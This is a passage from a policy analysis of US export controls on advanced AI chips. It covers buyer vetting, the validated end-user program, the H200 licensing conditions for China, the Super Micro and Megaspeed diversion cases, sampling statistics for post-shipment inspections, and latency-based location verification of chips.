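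BIS's general red flags include a buyer with little business background, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, and a freight company listed as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS published more specific warning signs for AI chips, such as a customer that had never bought them before the October 2022 controls, or a data center whose operator cannot show that it has enough power and cooling. The second sign is especially useful because the seller can check it. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 1,000 H100s need about 1.5 megawatts, so the operator in Johor should have an electricity contract of at least that size. The operator could forge a contract, but the seller can call the utility to confirm it.

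A seller that finds a red flag has to resolve it, apply for a license or drop the sale. If there are no red flags, it may generally take the buyer's word. It may not tell its sales staff to avoid awkward questions, since BIS can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. These rules still leave a lot to the judgment of people who often earn a commission on the sale.

Sellers often ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the end user, describes the end use and promises not to pass the chips to barred parties. A signature alone does not help the seller tell smugglers from honest buyers, because both will sign. The statement is more useful afterwards, when a false one can help prosecutors prove intent and a detailed one gives investigators something to check. For example, if the Johor operator has written that 125 servers will stay in a particular hall, investigators can count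 them.

The person who signs the statement is often abroad, where American prosecutors may not be able to arrest them. A statement that was true on the day of the sale can also be wrong a year later because the operator has new customers or owners.

### The data-center validated end-user program

Licensing each shipment separately is slow for a company that buys chips every few months. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end-user program to data centers. Officials examine the company once, in depth, and exporters can then send it approved chips without individual licenses. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls this a "streamlined process subject to security conditions".

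The program is the most detailed standard that the US government has written for vetting a foreign chip buyer. A firm with G42's history would have had a lot to explain:

| Subject | What officials examine | What they would have found at G42 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns and controls the company | Control by the UAE's national security adviser |
| Supply chain | Equipment and suppliers, including ties to listed firms | Huawei equipment |
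| Physical and network security | Who can enter the site or reach the systems | Possible access for Huawei's technicians |
| Reporting and on-site review | Records of the chips, and visits by US officials | Whether the answers above stayed true |

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security set FedRAMP High as the security standard for applicants, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). FedRAMP High is the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Applicants also had to meet requirements for personnel security and AI-specific cybersecurity.

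The owner of the chips applies to BIS, but different companies may own the building, guard it and run the network. An applicant that cannot vouch for the building, its security and the network must tell BIS who the other companies are, and BIS may require written assurances from them. An ordinary end-user statement would often omit those companies.

The decision process is also stricter than for a license. The departments must all agree to admit a company, so the Defense Department can block an applicant that Commerce wants to approve. A majority of the departments can remove a company.

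Much of the first assessment still depends on the applicant's own documents, but the applicant knows that inspectors may visit and that it could lose access to all future chips. This gives it a stronger incentive to tell the truth than if only a single sale were at stake.

The FedRAMP High security standard can stop a Chinese intelligence service from breaking into a data center, but it doesn't stop the operator from accepting a Chinese developer as a customer. To prevent that, officials would also need to vet the data center's customers.

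### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration built a worldwide system around this program. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions, and gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Macau and the countries in Group D:5 got no allocation.

Chips for validated companies did not count against a country's allocation. The rule divided the program in two:

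- A universal validated end user had to come from the United States or one of 18 close partners. A single authorization covered its data centers in many countries.
- A national validated end user could come from anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. It needed an authorization for each country and had its own limit on computing power.

G42 could have applied for the national version. A company that passed could have expanded well beyond its country's allocation, so applicants had a strong incentive to accept the inspections and disclosures.

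BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw the rule for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The delay between the announcement and the formal withdrawal also led to the doubts about the headquarters test.

On November 19, 2026, BIS rescinded most of the rule, as Morrison Foerster explain:

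| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for chips | Rescinded; BIS restored the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five countries |
| Control on AI model weights | Rescinded |
| Several license exceptions | Rescinded |
| License exception for manufacturing advanced chips abroad | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |

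The last item matters most for diversion because it lets BIS restrict what happens to a foreign-made chip even in a country that needs no license, such as Norway.

The universal and national versions of the validated end-user program depended on the Diffusion Rule. The original data-center program came from a separate 2024 rule, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule does not by itself end it, and it probably continues in its earlier form. It offers companies less than it did in January 2025, though, because there are no longer country allocations to get around. The UAE has its own list of approved entities, which gives firms there another way to get chips without individual licenses.

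### Licenses for five more countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were outside the restored country groups, so the November rule added them by name. The license requirement covers transfers within these countries as well as shipments to them. If the Johor operator sells its servers to another Malaysian company, that sale needs a license.

When Greg Lui allegedly sent 27 AI servers to Kuala Lumpur, no US official had to approve the Malaysian recipient. An official would now see the recipient's name before shipment, and could ask why it needed the servers and where it would install them. A convincing front company might still be approved, but the smuggler would have to prepare one and wait for a decision.

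The exclusion for US-headquartered recipients applies only if the exporter reports the shipment. It makes some sense, because American investigators can search the parent company's offices and seize its assets. It also spares the large American cloud companies thousands of applications.

Several of the alleged smugglers were American companies. A front company in Florida could open a Malaysian subsidiary and try to receive chips there under the exclusion. The reporting requirement gives BIS a record of who received them, but that would do more to help an investigation than to prevent the shipment. Limiting the exclusion to companies with an established data-center business would have been safer.

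### The conditions for selling H200s to China

When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, Nvidia said that having Commerce vet the customers would "strike a thoughtful balance", according to Fortune. But under the rule that followed on January 15, 2026, Commerce relies on certifications from the exporter, which has to get much of its information from the Chinese buyer.

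Most of the certifications concern American supply, sales volume and chip performance rather than the buyer. To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must show that its sales to China will stay within the 50% cap and will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. A laboratory in the United States, independent of all parties to the deal, must confirm the performance of the chips in each shipment, though it may test a sample. The test could reveal that Nvidia had sent a faster chip than the license allows, but not that the buyer had given a false name.

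Only two of the six main conditions concern the people who will get the chips. The recipient must screen remote users, and transactions must not violate the existing restrictions on end users and end uses. The application must also describe the site's physical security. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

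Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. H200s sent from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do H200s meant for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore. This is odd if the aim is to monitor how Tencent uses the chips, since American officials can visit a site in Singapore far more easily.

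In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published some of the license records, using a power the law gives Congress to release applications that are normally confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about 26%. Some of the other applications may have been pending rather than refused.

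The approvals cover more than six times as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggling in 2024. *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, along with Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their purchases. The list does not by itself prohibit exports, so BIS could lawfully approve these sales. But the approvals are hard to reconcile with BIS's original argument that China's civilian and military sectors are too closely linked to separate.

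Mast's committee also says that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries for some sales. The committee has not shown that these companies smuggled anything.

Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was restricting imports, and Nvidia had stopped selling licensed chips of that generation to China. American vetting before shipment had already ended for those chips because the export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. At that point, China's import policy was doing more to keep them out of Chinese data centers than American licensing was.

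*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that, according to procurement records, a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. Someone may have resold licensed chips to the university, but smuggling is at least as likely, since Hao Global was already dealing in H200s in 2024 and 2025, before any licensed sales.

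### New Matrix and the empty office

The best public test of the vetting so far is the case of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department cleared in early 2026 to build H200s into AI computers. In November, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of a New York Times report, described the company's registered office in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The office was an empty gray shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the park's management office had no record of it.

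New Matrix was less than a year old when it got its approval and 17 months old at the time of the report. Two of its main owners also appear in corporate filings for businesses tied to the Chinese private equity firm Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Commerce put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping China acquire sensitive semiconductor companies (Mills, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, 2026). Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

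Mills writes that Commerce approved H200 sales to New Matrix, but the original report describes the company as an assembler. An assembler passes the finished servers on to someone else, so officials would have needed to vet both New Matrix and its customers, and check that the number of chips leaving its factory matched the number that went in.

Commerce did not publicly explain why it approved New Matrix. A BIS spokesman told the New York Times that the agency carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Penalties and enforcement officers mostly deal with violations after they happen, so these figures are little evidence of how BIS checked New Matrix.

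Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, argued that China's military would have no good reason to rely on American products and pointed out that the Chinese government strictly limits H200 imports. His first argument is weak, since a military-linked university had bought H200s weeks earlier.

There may be an innocent explanation. Companies often register at an address where they do little work, and New Matrix may have given BIS the location of a real factory. The connection to Wise Road is also indirect. Even BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would cover only companies at least half owned by listed parties, and the New York Times did not report that Wise Road owned that much of New Matrix. It also did not report that New Matrix had received or diverted any chips.

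The approval still looks like a failure of vetting. A new company with no visible business and owners linked to a blacklisted fund closely fits BIS's own red flags. A private seller that ignored those signs would have trouble justifying the sale to BIS. If officials knew about the signs and had good explanations for them, they could have told the newspaper, without revealing anything confidential, that they had checked the site.

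In September the New York Times had also found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another approved company, which analysts link to the listed server maker Inspur. Commerce has cleared about two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, so at least two of them, or about one in twelve, had no visible presence at their listed address. The reporters may have checked the most suspicious companies first, and the others may all be genuine.

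Before approving New Matrix, BIS could easily have asked it for a lease, an electricity bill and photographs of its assembly line. On-site inspections by American officials are harder to arrange, because formal checks in China need the Chinese government's cooperation.

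## What can an inspection establish after delivery?

Before shipment, officials have to judge a sale mostly from documents and promises. After delivery, an inspector can visit the data center in Johor and compare the servers in its racks with the seller's shipping records. A missing server is harder to explain away than a vague answer on a form.

### How BIS carries out an end-use check

A post-shipment verification is the equivalent of a pre-license check after delivery. Export control officers make many of these visits. They are BIS enforcement staff stationed at American embassies and consulates in cities such as Beijing, Dubai and Singapore. Agents also fly in from the United States, and embassy commercial staff do some checks.

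The officer starts with the export records, which list the recipient, the goods and the declared use. At the site, the officer asks to see the goods, compares their serial numbers with the shipping papers, interviews staff and considers whether the place fits its declared purpose. A company with 1,000 GPUs and no cooling system, for example, would need to explain how it uses them. If the company says it has resold the goods, the officer asks for the sales records.

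American officers have no police powers abroad. They can't force entry, seize a server or make an employee answer questions, so they need the company's consent and usually the host government's. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend.

Asking for consent gives the company advance notice of an inspection. The company may use the time to find its paperwork, but a dishonest operator can also use it to fill empty racks. It could move the same servers from one site to another between visits, unless inspectors record the serial numbers at both sites.

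### When a check fails or a government blocks it

If an officer finds that the goods have gone to a barred user, BIS can refuse future licenses, add the company to the Entity List or start a criminal investigation. The result is often less clear, such as when the officer finds nobody at the address or the company cannot show what it did with the goods.

The Unverified List is for companies whose reliability BIS could not confirm. Exporters may not use license exceptions to supply them. If a shipment needs no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the company describes the end use and agrees to cooperate with checks.

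Being listed is a mild penalty for a company buying AI chips. A company in Malaysia needs a license for them whether or not it is listed, and a listed company in Norway, where most buyers need no license, would only have to sign another promise. The listing does more harm to the company's reputation, since banks and suppliers may avoid the company.

The Entity List is a stronger threat than the Unverified List. Under a policy that BIS announced on October 7, 2022, a host government that prevents a check on a company has 60 days to allow it before BIS starts adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List. China had been blocking checks for about two years, but by December 2022 it had allowed enough of them for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List.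 Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

The policy punishes a company for its government's decision, which is harsh on a private Chinese firm that cannot overrule a ministry. This objection is weaker for G42, because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

### How much BIS can inspect

BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave the agency $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The more than 90 enforcement officers that BIS says it hired in 2026 should help, though most presumably work in the United States.

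BIS has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, enough to fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. If identifying each server took five minutes, one officer could check them all once in about 9,200 hours, or less than five years of full-time work.

Inspecting chips after delivery is more feasible than their number suggests. AI servers sit together in large halls, so one visit can cover thousands of them. BIS's bigger problems are getting permission, arriving before the operator has time to prepare, and having officers who can tell a working server from a dummy.

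### How many servers an inspector has to check

An inspector rarely has time to identify every server, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose an operator declares N servers, M of them are missing, and the inspector checks n chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the chance that the whole sample comes from servers that are still there. If the sample is small compared with the hall, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

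P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of servers that are missing, M/N. If 1% are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a server that is present. The chance that this happens 50 times in a row is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the inspector finds at least one missing server about 40% of the time.

The table uses 2,107 declared servers, the number in the Super Micro case.

| Servers missing | Chance of a gap in 50 checks | In 100 checks | In 300 checks |
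|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 21 (1%) | 40% | 64% | 96% |
| 105 (5%) | 92% | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| All 2,107, with replicas that the inspector accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An inspector needs to check about 280 servers to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing, which would take one person about three working days at five minutes per server. That 1% is 21 servers holding 168 GPUs, so the check could easily miss a theft of a few dozen chips. Missing servers also do not prove diversion, since a hall of this size will usually have a few machines away for repair.

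These probabilities hold only under certain conditions:

- **The sample is random.** The inspector should draw serial numbers from the seller's records on arrival. If the operator chooses the racks, it will choose full ones.
- **The inspector can reach every rack.** An operator could declare 105 servers to be in a locked room and refuse entry to protect a customer's privacy. Sampling the other 2,002 would then reveal nothing.
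- **The identity comes from the hardware.** A sticker is easy to move. A working server can be switched on, and its software will then report the serial numbers stored in the GPUs. A replica can't do this, although a skilled operator might be able to fake the software's answer.

### The 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers that a customer in Southeast Asia had bought, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at replicas, because the real servers had already gone to China.

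The customer, which the indictment calls Company-1, had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At $280,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that would be nearly 9,000 machines, so the count of 2,107 covered less than a quarter of them. The share would be higher if many held the more expensive B200s. Even if the count had been perfect, the inspectors would have had thousands of other servers to trace.

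Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious of Company-1 and, as its orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Co-founder Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-center space.

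The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, includes photographs of some of the dummies at a rented warehouse during the August audit. According to the indictment, as quoted in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, an auditor who should have been at one inspection was instead "offsite, entertaining himself" at Company-1's expense.

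The warehouse location should have worried the auditors, because servers in storage do no computing and AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out. A company might store servers for a few weeks while it finishes a data center, but it would be strange to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them in boxes for long. The auditors could also have asked Company-1 for an electricity contract of about 25 megawatts, which is what 2,107 servers need, including cooling.

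The Commerce Department did its own post-shipment verification on December 19, 2025. The day before, a camera recorded Willy Sun, the broker in the case, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, according to EconoTimes. The U.S. Attorney's Office says they labeled both the dummy servers and their boxes, then packed the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Some were dummies the company's auditors had seen in August. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing Company-1.

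This may not have fooled the Commerce inspectors. The U.S. Attorney's Office calls it an "attempt" to pass the inspection. In December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had been investigating the case "for over a year" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The criminal investigation therefore probably began before the visit, so the inspectors may have expected a deception.

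If the allegations are true, the August audit failed mainly because it relied on labels and appearances to identify the servers. A larger sample would not have helped, even if the auditor had read all 2,107 stickers. With every real server gone, the auditor would have discovered the problem by switching on a single machine.

An auditor who does not know what to look for on the first replica will probably accept all the others for the same reason, so the checks are not independent. If they were, and the auditor had a one-in-ten chance of recognizing each replica, 50 checks would expose the scheme more than 99% of the time.

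The audit was also not fully independent. Super Micro was checking a customer worth $2.5 billion to it, and one of the people allegedly undermining the audit sat on Super Micro's board. A government inspector would not have had that conflict of interest, but would have seen the same dummies.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea makes the account of the staged inspection considerably stronger than an untested accusation, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt. The court docket dates the plea to October 8, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro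 contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), while EconoTimes dates the written agreement to November 12. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the men had deceived the company and broken its rules.

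### Megaspeed's origins and purchases

The Super Micro case has since become connected to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed was part of 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, until 2023. After that, it had no Chinese parent on paper, so the headquarters test did not cover it, and it could lawfully buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Bloomberg later put its imports at $4.6 billion or more, including about 136,000 GPUs, nearly 60 times as many as INF Tech was using in Jakarta. Much of the equipment was for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed has said it complies with the law, including US export controls.

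Nvidia told the New York Times that it had itself visited several Megaspeed sites, seen a small commercial cloud business of a kind the export rules allowed, and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products.

The description of the cloud as "small" is hard to reconcile with the import figures. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 136,000 GPUs would use about 200 megawatts, far more than a small cloud would. Either Bloomberg's figure is far too high, Nvidia saw only some of the chips, or "small" was the wrong word. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing how many GPUs it counted at each site and how it identified them.

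### The investigations of Megaspeed

The U.S. Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June.

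Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months before it publicly said, in October 2025, that it had found no reason to suspect diversion. Nothing in that statement indicated that sales had stopped. However, a supplier can reasonably drop a customer under investigation without proof of wrongdoing.

BIS agents also visited Megaspeed in June 2025 with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The joint statement calls this an on-site end-use check but does not specify which site the agents visited, whether they counted servers or what they concluded. If they went only to Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could examine records and question people but not count chips in Malaysia or Indonesia.

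The Justice Department then took the lead and, on December 8, 2026, announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly used his own companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao is a fugitive. The new indictment also names Liaw and Chang but does not charge Megaspeed.

*Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) summarizes allegations about a way around Super Micro's vetting. Megaspeed allegedly could not pass Super Micro's compliance process, so in about January 2025 a broker was told to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed in late February. Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao, and a few weeks after April 1, someone told a Southeast Asian company to order another 1,000 servers for a Chinese conglomerate with military ties.

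Super Micro replied that it had blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed "was never a customer or end user" (Ehsan, 2026, *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*). Ehsan points out that this does not explain how servers could have left through another company. It is also difficult for Super Micro to rule out any company as an end user if its own staff were falsifying the end-user records.

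Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. Since November 8, its board had been looking into a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and compliance with export rules. In a filing on December 4, the company added that it was re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country. Investigations in Singapore continue. Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a shipment could break American law without breaking Singapore's. The police finding is therefore weak evidence that no diversion took place.

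### The dispute over Commerce's inquiry

In November 2026, news that Commerce had paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request led to accusations that officials had gone easy on Megaspeed or Nvidia. As of November 11, nobody had reported charges against either company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed.

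The two departments issued their joint statement on November 16, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They presented the change as a handover to criminal prosecutors after the June 2025 visit. The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees were not satisfied and gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until December 1 to provide records showing whether the inquiry had been halted or transferred, and whether Nvidia had contacted investigators, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

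The pause is not suspicious in itself. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to wait, because a separate inquiry can warn suspects or produce conflicting witness statements. The charges against Shao also make it harder to argue that the government had suppressed the case.

The critics' argument about the delay is stronger. Almost 18 months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and the charges against Shao. Prosecutors need time to build a criminal case, but BIS can add a company to the Entity List on much less evidence than a jury would require. If officials saw enough in June 2025 to justify a criminal investigation, they should explain whether they considered restricting Megaspeed in the meantime. The question of whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry is more serious, but no public evidence shows that it did.

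### What a passed inspection proves

Suppose inspectors arrive in Johor without warning, pick 280 of 2,107 servers at random, switch them on and read the serial numbers from the GPUs. If nothing is missing, they can be fairly confident that the operator has at least 99% of its declared servers, because they would have had a 95% chance of noticing if 1% were gone. This is good evidence of possession, and much better than an end-user statement.

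An inspection provides evidence only about the day it takes place. The smugglers who allegedly supplied DeepSeek reportedly waited for their servers to pass inspection before taking them apart. An operator that expects one visit a year can do the same. Inspectors can make this riskier by returning at random times, but each return visit needs the same permission as the first. Remote checks of a chip's location could help cover the time between visits.

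The inspection establishes very little about how the chips are used. If the servers hold H100s, the hall has 16,856 of them. A Chinese developer needs only about 760, or 4.5% of the hall, to reach BIS's limit on remote computing power. The inspectors could find every server present and running while the operator was well over the limit, because they can't tell by looking at an H100 whose model it is training. For the same reason, an inspection that found all of G42's chips in Abu Dhabi would not show that G42 had kept its promises about customers.

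Inspectors have to ask for contracts, bills and usage logs to learn how the chips are used. BIS can make access to these records a condition of a license, but the operator keeps them and can leave things out. Electricity use is a useful cross-check because the utility measures it separately. If the logs show that 40% of the chips are idle but the utility's meter shows a hall at nearly full load, the operator probably has undeclared customers. But this comparison would not expose a Chinese customer that rents through a reseller.

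## Can a chip prove where it is?

An inspector might visit the data center in Johor once a year, but a server could check over the internet every day that the chips are still there, or at least that they are not in China. This is called location verification. The leading method times how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Network researchers have located ordinary computers this way since at least 2004.

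### How the reply time limits the distance

Suppose BIS has a trusted server in Singapore, just across the border from Johor. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks that the signature came from that particular chip.
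4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random, or the owner could prepare replies in advance. Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal traveling both ways. Light moves through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of up to 100 km. In a vacuum, light moves at about 300,000 km a second, which allows up to 150 km per millisecond.

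Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart. A signal from a server in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back over fiber, and would take at least 17 over a perfect radio or laser link. If a chip's reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away if the signal traveled over fiber, or 750 km if it traveled by radio or laser, so it cannot be in Shenzhen.

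A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because the chip may be far away, or it may be in Johor with its traffic taking an indirect route. An owner can always delay a reply, so regulators need a cutoff time, after which they treat the chip's location as unconfirmed.

### Why real replies take longer

Cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment adds further delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), shows the effect using measured internet delays. The table converts the report's figures into round-trip times and adds approximate distances.

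| Route | Real distance | Round trip | Limit in fiber | Limit in vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo to Osaka | 400 km | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai to Osaka | 1,400 km | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,270 km |
| Shanghai to Seoul | 870 km | 356 ms | 35,600 km | 53,400 km |

A chip in Tokyo passes when the server is in Osaka, because the delay places it within 933 km of the server, and a circle of that radius stops just short of China. If the owner resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the radius grows to 4,848 km and the circle includes China, so an official should ask questions. The Seoul measurement is useless because its radius is greater than about 20,000 km, the longest distance between any two places on Earth. Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is, but the delay from Seoul is almost the same for both cities.

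The vacuum limit is safer because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. But it would put part of northeast China within range of the Tokyo chip, so an honest owner would fail the test. IAPS estimates from some experiments with real delays that honest chips could fail this way more than half the time. The simplest remedy is a closer server. If a server in Tokyo got the chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, even the vacuum limit would place the chip within 300 km.

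Several servers can narrow the area further. If a chip is within 600 km of each of two servers that are 1,000 km apart, it must be where the circles around them overlap, an area about 660 km long and 200 km wide. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that uses past delays to each server to estimate the chip's most likely position. This estimate is more precise, but it can be wrong when traffic patterns change, while the distance limit depends only on physics.

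Diversion to China is easy to rule out for chips in the UAE. The nearest Chinese territory is more than 2,300 km from Abu Dhabi, so a local server could accept any reply that arrived within 15 milliseconds, even assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Diversion to Iran, which is also in Country Group D:5, is much harder to rule out because the Iranian mainland is about 150 km from Dubai.

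### Keys, servers and regular contact

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone who copied the key could have another computer answer from an approved place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, Tee and Happel warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in the hardware, and their prototype recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. Their tests were small, and the method may struggle to tell millions of GPUs apart.

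The servers also need protection, because anyone who controls one can report false times. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen servers would cover the world and cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Later estimates are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Even the top figure is about the price of 45 eight-GPU servers.

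A chip also needs power and a network connection to reply. It has neither in a shipping container or a warehouse, so smugglers could still divert it before anyone installs it. If a chip doesn't reply, it could be under repair, cut off by a network fault or running offline in China.

Chips will often stop replying briefly, but they should rarely stop for good. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case, with 16,856 GPUs, would lose about 76 GPUs a year to ordinary faults. If thousands stopped replying in the same month, BIS would have a strong reason to send an inspector.

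The dummy servers in that case could not have signed a challenge. But they were in a warehouse, where real servers would not have responded either, so the smugglers would have had an excuse for a while. A deadline for installing and connecting the chips would have limited how long they could use it.

### Tests and measured accuracy

Researchers have built a working prototype of location verification for H100s, which Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers on Google's cloud, which suggests a verification network could rent existing machines instead of installing its own.

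Estimates of accuracy vary a lot, mainly because they assume different numbers of servers:

- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the method can typically identify only the country, though a very close server could be much more precise.
- IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. It cites one algorithm with a median error below 10 km where server coverage was excellent.
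- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, or 32 km, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

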